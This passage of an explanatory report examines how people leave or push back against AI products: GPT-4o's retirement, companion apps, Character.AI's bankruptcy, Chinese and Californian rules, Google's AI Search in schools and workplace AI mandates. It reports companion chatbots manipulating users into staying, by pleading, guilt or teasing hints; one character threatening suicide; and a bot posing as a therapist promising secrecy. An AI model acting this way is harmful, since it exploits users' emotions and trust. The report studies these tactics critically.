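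Continued paid access restores the most, because people keep the model itself. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets paying users talk to it. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-4o available to paying users between its two withdrawals. But the people most likely to pay for an old companion are the most attached to it, so the company earns money from the users it has most reason to worry about, and could raise the price because they have nowhere else to go. In September 2025, OpenAI tried to limit the danger by sending sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had picked. Many users then felt they were paying for GPT-4o and getting something else. In Wu's sample, 21% of posts that made a demand objected to this or to similar interference with the model.

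Archiving a model does less for users but carries less risk. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Companies seldom delete weights, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. If nobody can use the archived model, it can't flatter anyone, but Rui's friend can't talk to it either. She might get some comfort from knowing that it could return.

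Publishing the weights would end her dependence on OpenAI and prevent anyone from taking the model away from her again, but it would also mean that nobody could fix the model, recall it or keep it from a teenager in distress. The Austrian-led coalition points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously, but those ratings don't cover the harms in the lawsuits. *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that the model has 200 to 500 billion weights, far more than an ordinary laptop can run, so most people would depend on another company to host it.

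Transfer to a newer model works best for people who used GPT-4o as a tool. OpenAI moved their conversations and custom GPTs automatically, and a few written instructions can probably recover much of the style they liked. A successful transfer is harder to define for people who used GPT-4o as a companion. Some who moved their companions to GPT-5.2 despaired because, unlike GPT-4o, it would not say "I love you." OpenAI could train the new model to say it and to agree as warmly as GPT-4o did, but the more the new model resembled GPT-4o, the less reason OpenAI would have had to retire GPT-4o.

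## Companion chatbots that discourage goodbyes, and their young users

OpenAI removed GPT-4o against many users' wishes. Some companion apps have the opposite fault. Their chatbots discourage people from ending even one conversation. Ending a conversation is the smallest form of exit, since the user keeps her account and companion and can come back an hour later.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched about 25,000 conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg." They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and at some very long lengths more than half of conversations included one. So the people most involved with a chatbot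 are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o stood in for a human user and wrote four messages to the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now," and two researchers classified the reply.

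In the first five apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

The companies may not have planned all of these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and a jealous boyfriend in a role-play might grab a user's arm because someone wrote him that way. Some users may want that. But the replies came after only four exchanges, in conversations where nobody had asked for jealousy, and a companion can simply say goodbye, as Flourish does.

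To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and got either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

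| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
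| Begs the user not to leave | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer than a friendly farewell did, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity explained the longest stays. When Jessie hinted at one more thing to say, people asked what it was. After all five tactics, anger made people send more messages but not stay longer, apparently because they typed a quick objection and left. Guilt had no measurable effect, which is unsurprising because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

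De Freitas and colleagues cite Hirschman because an angry user who stays to complain is using what he called voice. But she is complaining to Jessie, the chatbot, and a company that counts messages could mistake her complaint for interest.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. Many people seem to find it hard to be rude even to software. One participant, whom Jessie had tried to restrain, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

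The longest average stay was still under two minutes, and the participants were paid, had no history with the chatbot, and had picked their goodbye from a list of three. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could be much easier to keep in the conversation, or much better at ignoring the chatbot's attempts to do so. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that hinting at one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so the tactic seems to work without attachment.

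The threat of users leaving would discourage apps from using the cruder tactics, because begging, demanding an answer and refusing to let go all made people want to quit more. Hinting at one more thing did not, although it kept people longest and they rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that tested different replies and kept whichever one held users without annoying them would probably settle on the hint.

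Adults do eventually leave these apps. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users over time, even though conversations can last as long as a gaming session. A user who dislikes one app's goodbyes can also try another. Exit probably protects a casual adult user fairly well, even if logging off takes her an extra minute or two each time.

### What young adults report

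Research from 2026 is consistent with the earlier findings, but none of the following studies repeats the experiments. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five widely used companion apps and found many game-like features and dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams. Her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should, but she left anyway. When she logged in years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A man who tried to leave Kindroid went back because his companions there could wave and move their mouths when they talked.

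When a 21-year-old Character.AI user tried to break up with a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a book she hadn't read, so she had no warning of how it might behave.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some who had already posted about their companions, so people with dramatic stories are probably overrepresented. Sixteen interviews also can't show how often a companion behaves like this. But several participants felt responsible for a companion that kept asking whether they loved it, a kind of pressure that the experiments could not create in 15 minutes.

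### Character.AI and its young users

Users of Character.AI talk with characters that they or other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued the company that October. Her complaint alleged that he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and that when his parents took away his phone, he looked for other devices so he could keep talking to it. Other families sued too, including the family of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died by suicide.

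*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled multiple suits in 2026. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused these deaths. Both children may have had other troubles, and a lonely or depressed teenager is more likely to turn to a companion chatbot.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. This protected minors without relying on them to leave, but it gave those attached to a character less than a month to say goodbye.

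A 14-year-old can close an app as easily as an adult can, but he needs a reason to, and a companion that is always kind and always available may look like the best thing in his life. His parents may understand the danger better and have the authority to step in, but they usually can't see the conversations. If he has drifted away from his friends, he has little to go back to, and he may feel that deleting the companion means abandoning someone. Setzer's parents did try to make him stop using his companion, but according to the complaint, he got around their efforts.

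In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, nearly three in four American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to state attorneys general, 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The true number could be higher, since children can lie about their age.

The evidence that minors become dependent is weaker, consisting mostly of lawsuits and individual accounts. De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments only on adults. Since adults felt they owed Jessie a polite excuse after 15 minutes, it is reasonable to guess that a child could easily feel more obliged to a companion they had talked to for several months, but these experiments didn't test that.

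Companions also help people. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which users turned to companions for support and relief from loneliness, especially when they had nobody to confide in or thought confiding in someone was too risky. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that talking to a companion can reduce loneliness because people feel heard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old autistic man, said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. But Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial in which companions took time and energy away from some people's human relationships.

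So a complete ban would probably take something useful from some teenagers. It doesn't follow that they should decide alone.

### What happens to the conversations when the company is sold

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Two weeks later the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on what data the company could sell. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

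On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer had existed for less than three weeks, and Harrison Dupré reports that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, is behind it. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that user information will move with the platform, so people will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

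This is good news for an adult who wants to talk to her companion next month, and better than what GPT-4o's users got. It is worse for an adult who quit the service in 2024 by deleting the app. If she never deleted her account, her conversations are probably still on the company's servers and would go to a buyer she has never heard of.

Some users may have confided in a character because it promised secrecy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me." Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's data. The company's exclusion of minors' accounts addresses part of their objection, but it covers only minors the company has identified, so a 15-year-old who signed up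 as a 20-year-old could still be counted as an adult.

### Laws on leaving and staying in California and China

California and China have both adopted rules for companion chatbots. California's governor approved SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on October 13, 2025. Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on April 10, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them article by article. The measures cover services that imitate a person to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction.

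| | California's SB 243, as enacted | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| Ending a conversation | No rule | Providers must offer an easy way to exit, stop promptly when a user asks, and not obstruct exit by continuing to interact |
| Reminders of time spent | At least every three hours, for users whom the operator knows to be minors | Every two hours of continuous use |
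| Emotional manipulation | No general ban | Providers may not induce dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions |
| Minors | Operators must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images | No virtual partners or relatives; other companion services need a guardian's consent for children under 14 |
| Closing the service | No rule | Advance notice where possible, with no minimum period |
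| Penalties | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and orders to stop the service |

The California Legislature considered two rules for SB 243 that are not in the enacted law. One would have restricted unpredictable rewards and attempts to increase use. The other, in a July 2025 version, would have made companies take reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged, according to the Legislature's summary. The enacted law does require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which responds more directly to the lawsuits.

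Break reminders address a different problem from chatbots that discourage goodbyes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a notice that tells minors to take a break and reminds them that the chatbot is not human. This could help a teenager who has lost track of time, but the notice would not have appeared in any of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, where people tried to leave after five or 15 minutes. A companion chatbot could also display the reminder and then respond with a plea to stay when the user tries to leave.

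The law firm Latham & Watkins says China's reminder applies when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, while Yuan and colleagues describe it as applying to anyone who exceeds two hours.

China's duty to let users exit applies much more directly to manipulative goodbyes. If a user taps an exit button or says a set phrase, a reply that ignores her or tries to keep her there seems to break the rule. It is less clear whether "I'm going to head off now" counts as a request to exit, or whether a single hint meant to make her curious counts as obstruction. *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), a November commentary in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报, argues that the system should respond immediately once a user wants to stop, and that companies should not use emotional pressure to keep her.

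郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that the Measures encourage companies to develop services for people with special needs and for keeping older people company. Adults may still have virtual partners.

### Chinese users who lost their companions

Some of China's largest AI companies nevertheless removed the characters that users had created. Tencent closed the feature in its Yuanbao app on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen closed theirs in July. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the removals mainly to the expense of complying and uncertainty about the rules. Companies were unsure what counted as "emotional" interaction, so some preferred to remove the feature. Other companion apps, including Maoxiang and Xingye, stayed open with tighter limits for minors.

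Yuan and colleagues studied how users responded. They collected posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network, between April 10 and August 10, 2026, and used a language model to pick out 1,556 that seemed relevant. They sampled 120 of these and analyzed the 89 that were still online, along with about 3,400 comments and replies. They paraphrased every quotation to protect the person who wrote it.

Some users kept the old account in case the companion came back. Others moved the companion's description and their chat history to another app, then tested whether the companion remembered them. One found that conversation still came naturally and that it still had details from earlier chats. Another said that the companion's manner had changed, and that it felt like losing a lover a second time.

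Doubao let users view and copy their chat histories for three months after it closed the feature, until October 15. Qianwen told users to save theirs before the shutdown, when they would lose access. The Measures require companies to let users copy their data, but don't require a format that other apps can read.

Users blamed the regulators, the companies or both. Some pointed out that Maoxiang, also owned by ByteDance, was still open, and suspected the company of pushing them toward a product that made more money. Others replied that Maoxiang was a different kind of service with different safeguards. Yuan and colleagues could not determine the companies' motives.

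Voice was difficult to organize. Some Doubao users wanted to put pressure on ByteDance by flooding Maoxiang with bad reviews, and some called people who moved to it traitors. Maoxiang's users objected that they had companions to lose too. Some people who tried to complain to the companies couldn't reach anyone, and one could no longer reach the refund channel. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer site on the day the Measures took effect. One came from a self-described minor who had paid for a custom companion, which the app then restricted without notice.

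The people who posted may have been more distressed than those who said nothing, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The study can't show how common the grief was, or whether people felt better a few months later. It does show that forcing people to leave can hurt those a rule is meant to protect. Several posters had turned to AI because they had little other support, and some said they would have accepted age checks or a reasonable fee to keep their companions.

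Companies could make such endings less abrupt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which found more than 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities, reports that no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending. Users usually get a corporate announcement or nothing. On RedNote, users helped one another by sharing export tools and sorting through strangers' chat histories. When one user said they had no computer on which to rebuild a lost companion, someone told them to save the records first and rebuild later.

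## Google Search with AI in American schools

Parents who dislike a companion app can try to remove it from their child's phone, but they can't remove software from a school laptop, because the district chooses it and Google often supplies it. In 2026, Google and several large districts clashed over whether students should be able to search the web without AI.

Two features of Google Search were in dispute. AI Overview puts a generated summary above the ordinary results, whether or not the user wants one. AI Mode is a chatbot inside Search that opens when a user clicks on it or attaches a photo or file to a search. Both are separate from Gemini, Google's main chatbot.

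### From August to December 2026

The dispute began with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google Classroom, which teachers use to assign and collect work, offered Gemini only to students aged 18 and over until August 10, when Google opened it to all ages (Google, 2026). According to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), the change reached only districts that had already given students the Gemini app or a related study tool. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off for students.

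Google had announced the plan in June, and administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But several learned of the change only after it happened, according to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. A high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, found out from a news story. Microsoft, by contrast, keeps Copilot off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on for those aged 13 or over.

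In September the country's two largest districts set one-year limits on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's limit covers pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14). Los Angeles bars pupils of all ages from using AI on school devices. Both districts wanted time to write a policy, ABC News reports.

On November 3, Google announced that it would turn off Gemini and Search by default for pupils' school accounts and let administrators turn on the tools they wanted. The change is due early in 2027, according to *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026). This reversed the August policy for Gemini. But Search would be available only with AI, and Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that pupils at schools that banned AI "will not have access to search."

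Google at first seemed to be taking Search away from any school that refused Gemini. Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion," and parents' groups planned protests at Google's offices. *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) reports that Google then backed down on Gemini but not on AI Overviews.

Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, spoke at a Los Angeles school board committee on Friday, November 13. By Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from district laptops. The district did not announce the change, so the group asked parents for videos of their children's screens to confirm it. Officials later said they had temporarily suspended the feature. They used another company's blocking app, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). Fairfax County in Virginia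 reportedly developed its own browser plug-in to remove the AI summaries.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December. Google's new settings had not taken effect, and Los Angeles had not said how long its block would last. Some districts were considering other search engines or dropping Google entirely, and software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround (Altavena, 2026, *A big fight over a little box of text*).

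### Google's case and the districts' case

Google's claim that its new settings give schools "more choice, not less" is partly true. A district that does nothing will now get no AI, which matters because many people and institutions never change a default. Administrators can also turn on Search and leave Gemini off. But they can't choose Search without AI, which is what the districts in the dispute want.

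Google also argues that AI helps pupils learn. Its Guided Learning feature is meant to lead a pupil toward an answer without simply giving it to her. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) reports that Google is adding the feature to Classroom assignments and testing learning features in Search. If these work well, a pupil who is stuck on fractions might learn more from Search with AI than from ten links. Most pupils can already use AI on their phones, so it may be better for them to learn to use it with a teacher. The Ohio principal, whose school had Gemini turned off for lack of teacher training, told Jiang that what matters is "who is learning to use AI."

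The districts can argue, without proving that AI harms pupils, that a school should decide when to introduce it, after training teachers and checking the product. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that Google's August change did not give schools the time they normally take to do this. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles board member, accused Google in November of trying to "hold school districts hostage" soon after the two largest districts had limited AI.

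Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Rogelberg quotes a 2020 internal Google presentation on the value of reaching children at school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google says such documents mischaracterize its work. The presentation is also six years old, so it is weak evidence of why Google ties AI to Search now.

### Can Google separate Search from its AI?

Phillips could be referring to either search ranking or generated answers when he says that Search and AI are "deeply integrated." Google has used machine learning to rank search results for more than a decade, and removing it would make Search worse. But the districts only want a results page without generated answers, which is a much simpler change.

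Google can already produce a results page without an AI answer. Adding "-ai" to a query removes the AI answer from that search, Eng reports. Grabenstein (2026) reports in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* that Search also has a "Web" filter that shows only links, but users can select it only after the AI Overview has appeared. When testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) entered sensitive queries, Google sometimes chose not to generate an answer and returned only links. Schools have no setting that makes links-only results permanent.

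The blocks in Los Angeles and Fairfax show that a district can remove the summaries without Google's help, but a setting from Google would be better. The parents' videos showed that AI Overview was gone, but not whether pupils could still reach AI Mode. A blocker may also stop working when Google redesigns the page. In May 2026 Google added a box beneath each AI Overview that takes users into AI Mode, and districts that rely on a blocker have to keep up with such changes. Google also makes Chrome, the browser on Chromebooks, and its earlier rules for Chrome extensions limited what ad blockers could do.

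The claim that Google can't separate AI from Search is wrong about the page pupils see today. It could become more accurate if Google keeps rebuilding Search around AI, but that would result from Google's own design choices.

### Tests of AI Search on children's accounts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested AI Overview and AI Mode between May 19 and July 1, 2026. The researchers set up accounts for two imaginary children, aged 11 and 15, and turned on Google's filter for explicit content. They ran more than 2,600 test interactions and rated both features an "unacceptable risk," the lowest rating.

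In one test, Common Sense Media gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half math problem sets and half humanities essays. Each time, AI Mode produced a complete answer that a pupil could hand in. Common Sense Media does not report how many of the answers were correct or how often real pupils ask AI Mode to do their assignments. The result applies only to AI Mode, so if a district blocked only AI Overview, pupils could still use AI Mode to complete their homework.

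The researchers also tested five categories of severe harm: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation and deepfakes, beliefs that suggest a loss of contact with reality, disordered eating, and dangerous substances. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes. The researchers also judged which mental health and substance use queries called for a crisis line or medical referral, and counted how often each feature gave one.

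| Subject of the queries | AI Overview gave a referral | AI Mode gave a referral |
|---|---|---|
| All queries that called for a referral (214 per feature) | 58% | 77% |
| Suicide | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Mania | 11% | Not reported |

The researchers set their own threshold of 95%, which AI Mode met only for suicide. AI Overview, which pupils see without asking for it, did worse. It replied "grindset locked in!" to a tester who boasted about not having slept for three days.

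Google called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and said it could not reproduce many of the results. The first objection is partly fair, because the researchers wrote queries to find failures, so their percentages don't show how often children meet such failures in ordinary use. As for the second, a bad answer could easily be real and not appear again, because repeating an identical history question gave a materially different answer 43% of the time. Google also said it had fixed some of the problems, but the researchers had not checked this before publishing.

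The tests have other limits. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were family accounts rather than school-managed ones. The institute gets some of its funding from the makers of products it tests, though it says it keeps full control over its findings. The tests also did not include a comparison with Search without AI. When AI Mode gave no answer to a tester who felt like a burden to her family, the links shown instead included forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts, so removing the AI would not by itself make Search safe for a child in distress.

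Some results were good. Both features were right about 85% to 100% of the time on questions with known answers, and they reliably turned down romantic advances. But an 11-year-old is less likely than an adult to know that she should check a doubtful answer against other sources.

### Do answer summaries harm learning?

Three-quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use the AI answers in search results, according to a survey that Grabenstein cites. Common Sense Media argues that AI Mode can deprive pupils of the struggle through which they learn, but its tests didn't measure learning.

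Experiments with adults give this concern some support. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then write advice about it. Across seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, those who read summaries wrote sparser and less original advice. One experiment compared Google's AI Overview with its standard results. The experiments tested what people wrote soon after searching, not what they remembered months later.

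Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a study closer to the classroom, though it tested chatbots and not search summaries. They gave some Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot for math practice and others a version designed to give hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the hint version did about as well as the students who had practiced without AI.

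This result favors Guided Learning over a tool that gives answers, but it doesn't show that Guided Learning is better than no AI. In Common Sense Media's tests, AI Mode behaved like the ordinary chatbot. A district could reasonably wait for results from Google's pilots before turning on Search with AI, especially for young children.

### Who can leave

Every US state requires children to attend school. A family can move a child to a private school or teach them at home, but this takes money or a parent's time, and a private school may use Google too. Each person in a public school has some control over AI in Search.

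| Person | What they can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Add "-ai" to a search | She has to do it every time, and has no reason to if she wants the AI to do her homework |
| Parent | Block Google Search on the child's own devices | The school controls the school account |
| Teacher | Assign library databases or paper sources | The teacher can't change the district's settings |
| District | Block the AI, turn off Search or change supplier | The other options may be worse or expensive |

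A school account gives pupils more control over their data than over the AI in Search. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* says that pupils can turn off their saved search history, and that Google doesn't use this history to train generative AI models. But a pupil who turns off saved history will still see AI Overviews.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. Under Federal Trade Commission guidance, a school can consent for the parent if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

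The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) normally requires a parent's written consent before a school shares a pupil's records. Under one exception, a district can share records with an outside contractor without asking each family if the contractor does work school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls the contractor's use of the records.

There are good reasons for these rules. If every parent had to approve every program, a teacher with 30 pupils might never be able to use the same one with the whole class. Both laws protect data, but they don't give parents a say in how a school teaches. A school could comply with them and still give an eight-year-old a search engine that writes her essay. According to Grabenstein, states have pursued laws that go further by requiring that parents be notified about certain uses of AI and allowed to opt out.

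### One family's opt-out and a district's threat

If a family in Los Angeles persuades a school to let their daughter work without a laptop, she avoids AI Overviews, but her teacher has to prepare separate work for her, and she may miss whatever her classmates do together online. Google loses only one user, so it has no reason to change anything. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, *L*, the value to Google of keeping her, is close to zero.

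The Los Angeles district has half a million pupils, so *L* is much larger. Education accounts for about 60% of the Chromebook market, according to Rogelberg. If children do form lasting habits at school, Google could also lose some of them as adults. But Google can ignore the district's threat to leave unless the district has an acceptable alternative.

A school district would find it hard to leave Google entirely, because many schools use its laptops, documents and Classroom to assign work and communicate with pupils. If a new laptop costs $300, a district with 500,000 pupils would spend $150 million to replace every pupil's laptop, not counting the cost of moving files and retraining teachers.

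Changing only the search engine is much easier, because a Chromebook can open other search sites. Ross points out that districts would still have to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their own systems. Because the change is easier, a district's threat to make it is more credible, but Google would also lose less if the district followed through.

Google's policy may encourage this smaller exit. Unless it relies on a blocker, a district that keeps its ban on AI will lose Google Search when the new settings take effect and will need another way for pupils to search. Some schools may not mind losing it. Klein (2026) reports in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* that Common Sense Media already advises elementary schools to keep pupils off Google Search.

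The pressure may already have helped schools that never threatened to leave. Two months after New York and Los Angeles limited AI, Google decided to turn Gemini off by default for schools across the country, including small districts with no influence over the company. Google seems to have responded to the risk of losing customers, although it also faced bad press and political criticism, and it hasn't said that the two districts caused the change.

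Workarounds could weaken this effect. If Los Angeles can hide AI Overviews with its own blocker, it has less reason to keep pushing for a setting that every school could use. A small district without the staff to maintain a blocker would then lose a powerful ally, as the smaller shippers in Hirschman's story did when the railway's most demanding customers left. Cheap, reliable commercial blockers could help small districts, but those districts would then complain less to Google too.

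Families can influence a district more easily than they can influence Google. Parents can speak at board meetings and vote in board elections, and the board can use the district's size to bargain with Google. Eng reports that in Chicago, at least 11 newly elected school board members had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Los Angeles removed AI Overviews within three days of the committee meeting, but it had already restricted AI in September, so the parents may only have sped up the decision.

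When a district leaves, families who wanted to stay have to leave too. A pupil who is still learning English may find a short summary easier to read than a page of links, but under the Los Angeles ban she can't use one on her school laptop. Her parents can object to the board, but they may be outvoted, and she can't vote. A district could reduce this harm by allowing exceptions for pupils who need them, if its software can apply different settings to different pupils.

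A collective rule can also help pupils who use AI Mode for homework only because their classmates do, the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described. A district can apply such a rule to the whole class at once, but only on the devices and accounts it controls. Many pupils can still use AI at home by photographing the worksheet with their phones.

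## AI tools that employers require

An employee whose company requires an AI tool is like the pupil with the school laptop in that someone else decides whether she uses it, but she is an adult with a contract and can quit. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some employers make staff use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use, while others make them log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. The Post's report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), cites research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford. The research found that a mandate may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and comply without much thought.

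### From expectations to quotas

Some AI mandates are little more than strong encouragement. In April 2025 the head of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation" and that performance reviews would cover it. That summer Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who had not adopted its AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts both as mandates, although only Coinbase's staff lost their jobs for refusing.

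Chinese companies have set some of the most detailed targets for AI use, according to *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (贾, 2026). One internet company in Shenzhen wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and a lower share hurts their quarterly ratings. Programmers there post screenshots to dispute the tracking system's count when it credits code to them instead of to AI. Staff at the office app DingTalk may not write documents or take notes themselves. Programmers at some smaller companies buy their own tokens, which can cost a heavy user up to 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month.

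A mandate can also change a job after someone has accepted it. For *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed a developer called Dina, whom Amazon had hired two years earlier to write code. She said she now mostly fixed mistakes made by Kiro, the AI tool she was expected to use.

By the summer of 2026, some employers were scaling back their push for AI use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped their employees' AI use and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by it. The main reason was cost. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) describes companies whose AI bills had risen without a similar rise in productivity. The cuts benefited workers who disliked the tools, but there is little sign that employers made the cuts because workers objected or might leave.

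Employees who comply may lose their supervisors' trust. In experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time and those who had used it 24% of the time, according to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026).

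### How many workers must use AI, and how many pretend

The share of workers whose employers require them to use AI depends heavily on how a survey asks about it. In American higher education, 11% of respondents to EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* said they had to use AI tools for work. The figure was 15% in a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). But nearly 81% of the AAUP's respondents had to use educational software that contained AI, according to *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*, and many of them may not have thought of this as using AI.

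Surveys of the wider workforce come mostly from companies with something to sell, and their results differ. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* says that only 6% of American workers reported that their employer required AI. Omni Calculator found that 22% had official tools they were expected to use. Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports that three-quarters of full-time professionals surveyed by the hiring platform Howdy said their employer expected them to use AI. An expectation is looser than a requirement, which probably explains part of the gap.

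About a quarter of Omni Calculator's 918 respondents had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. A sixth of Howdy's respondents pretended to use AI. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports in a headline that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse" AI mandates. That figure is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most workers have no such mandate.

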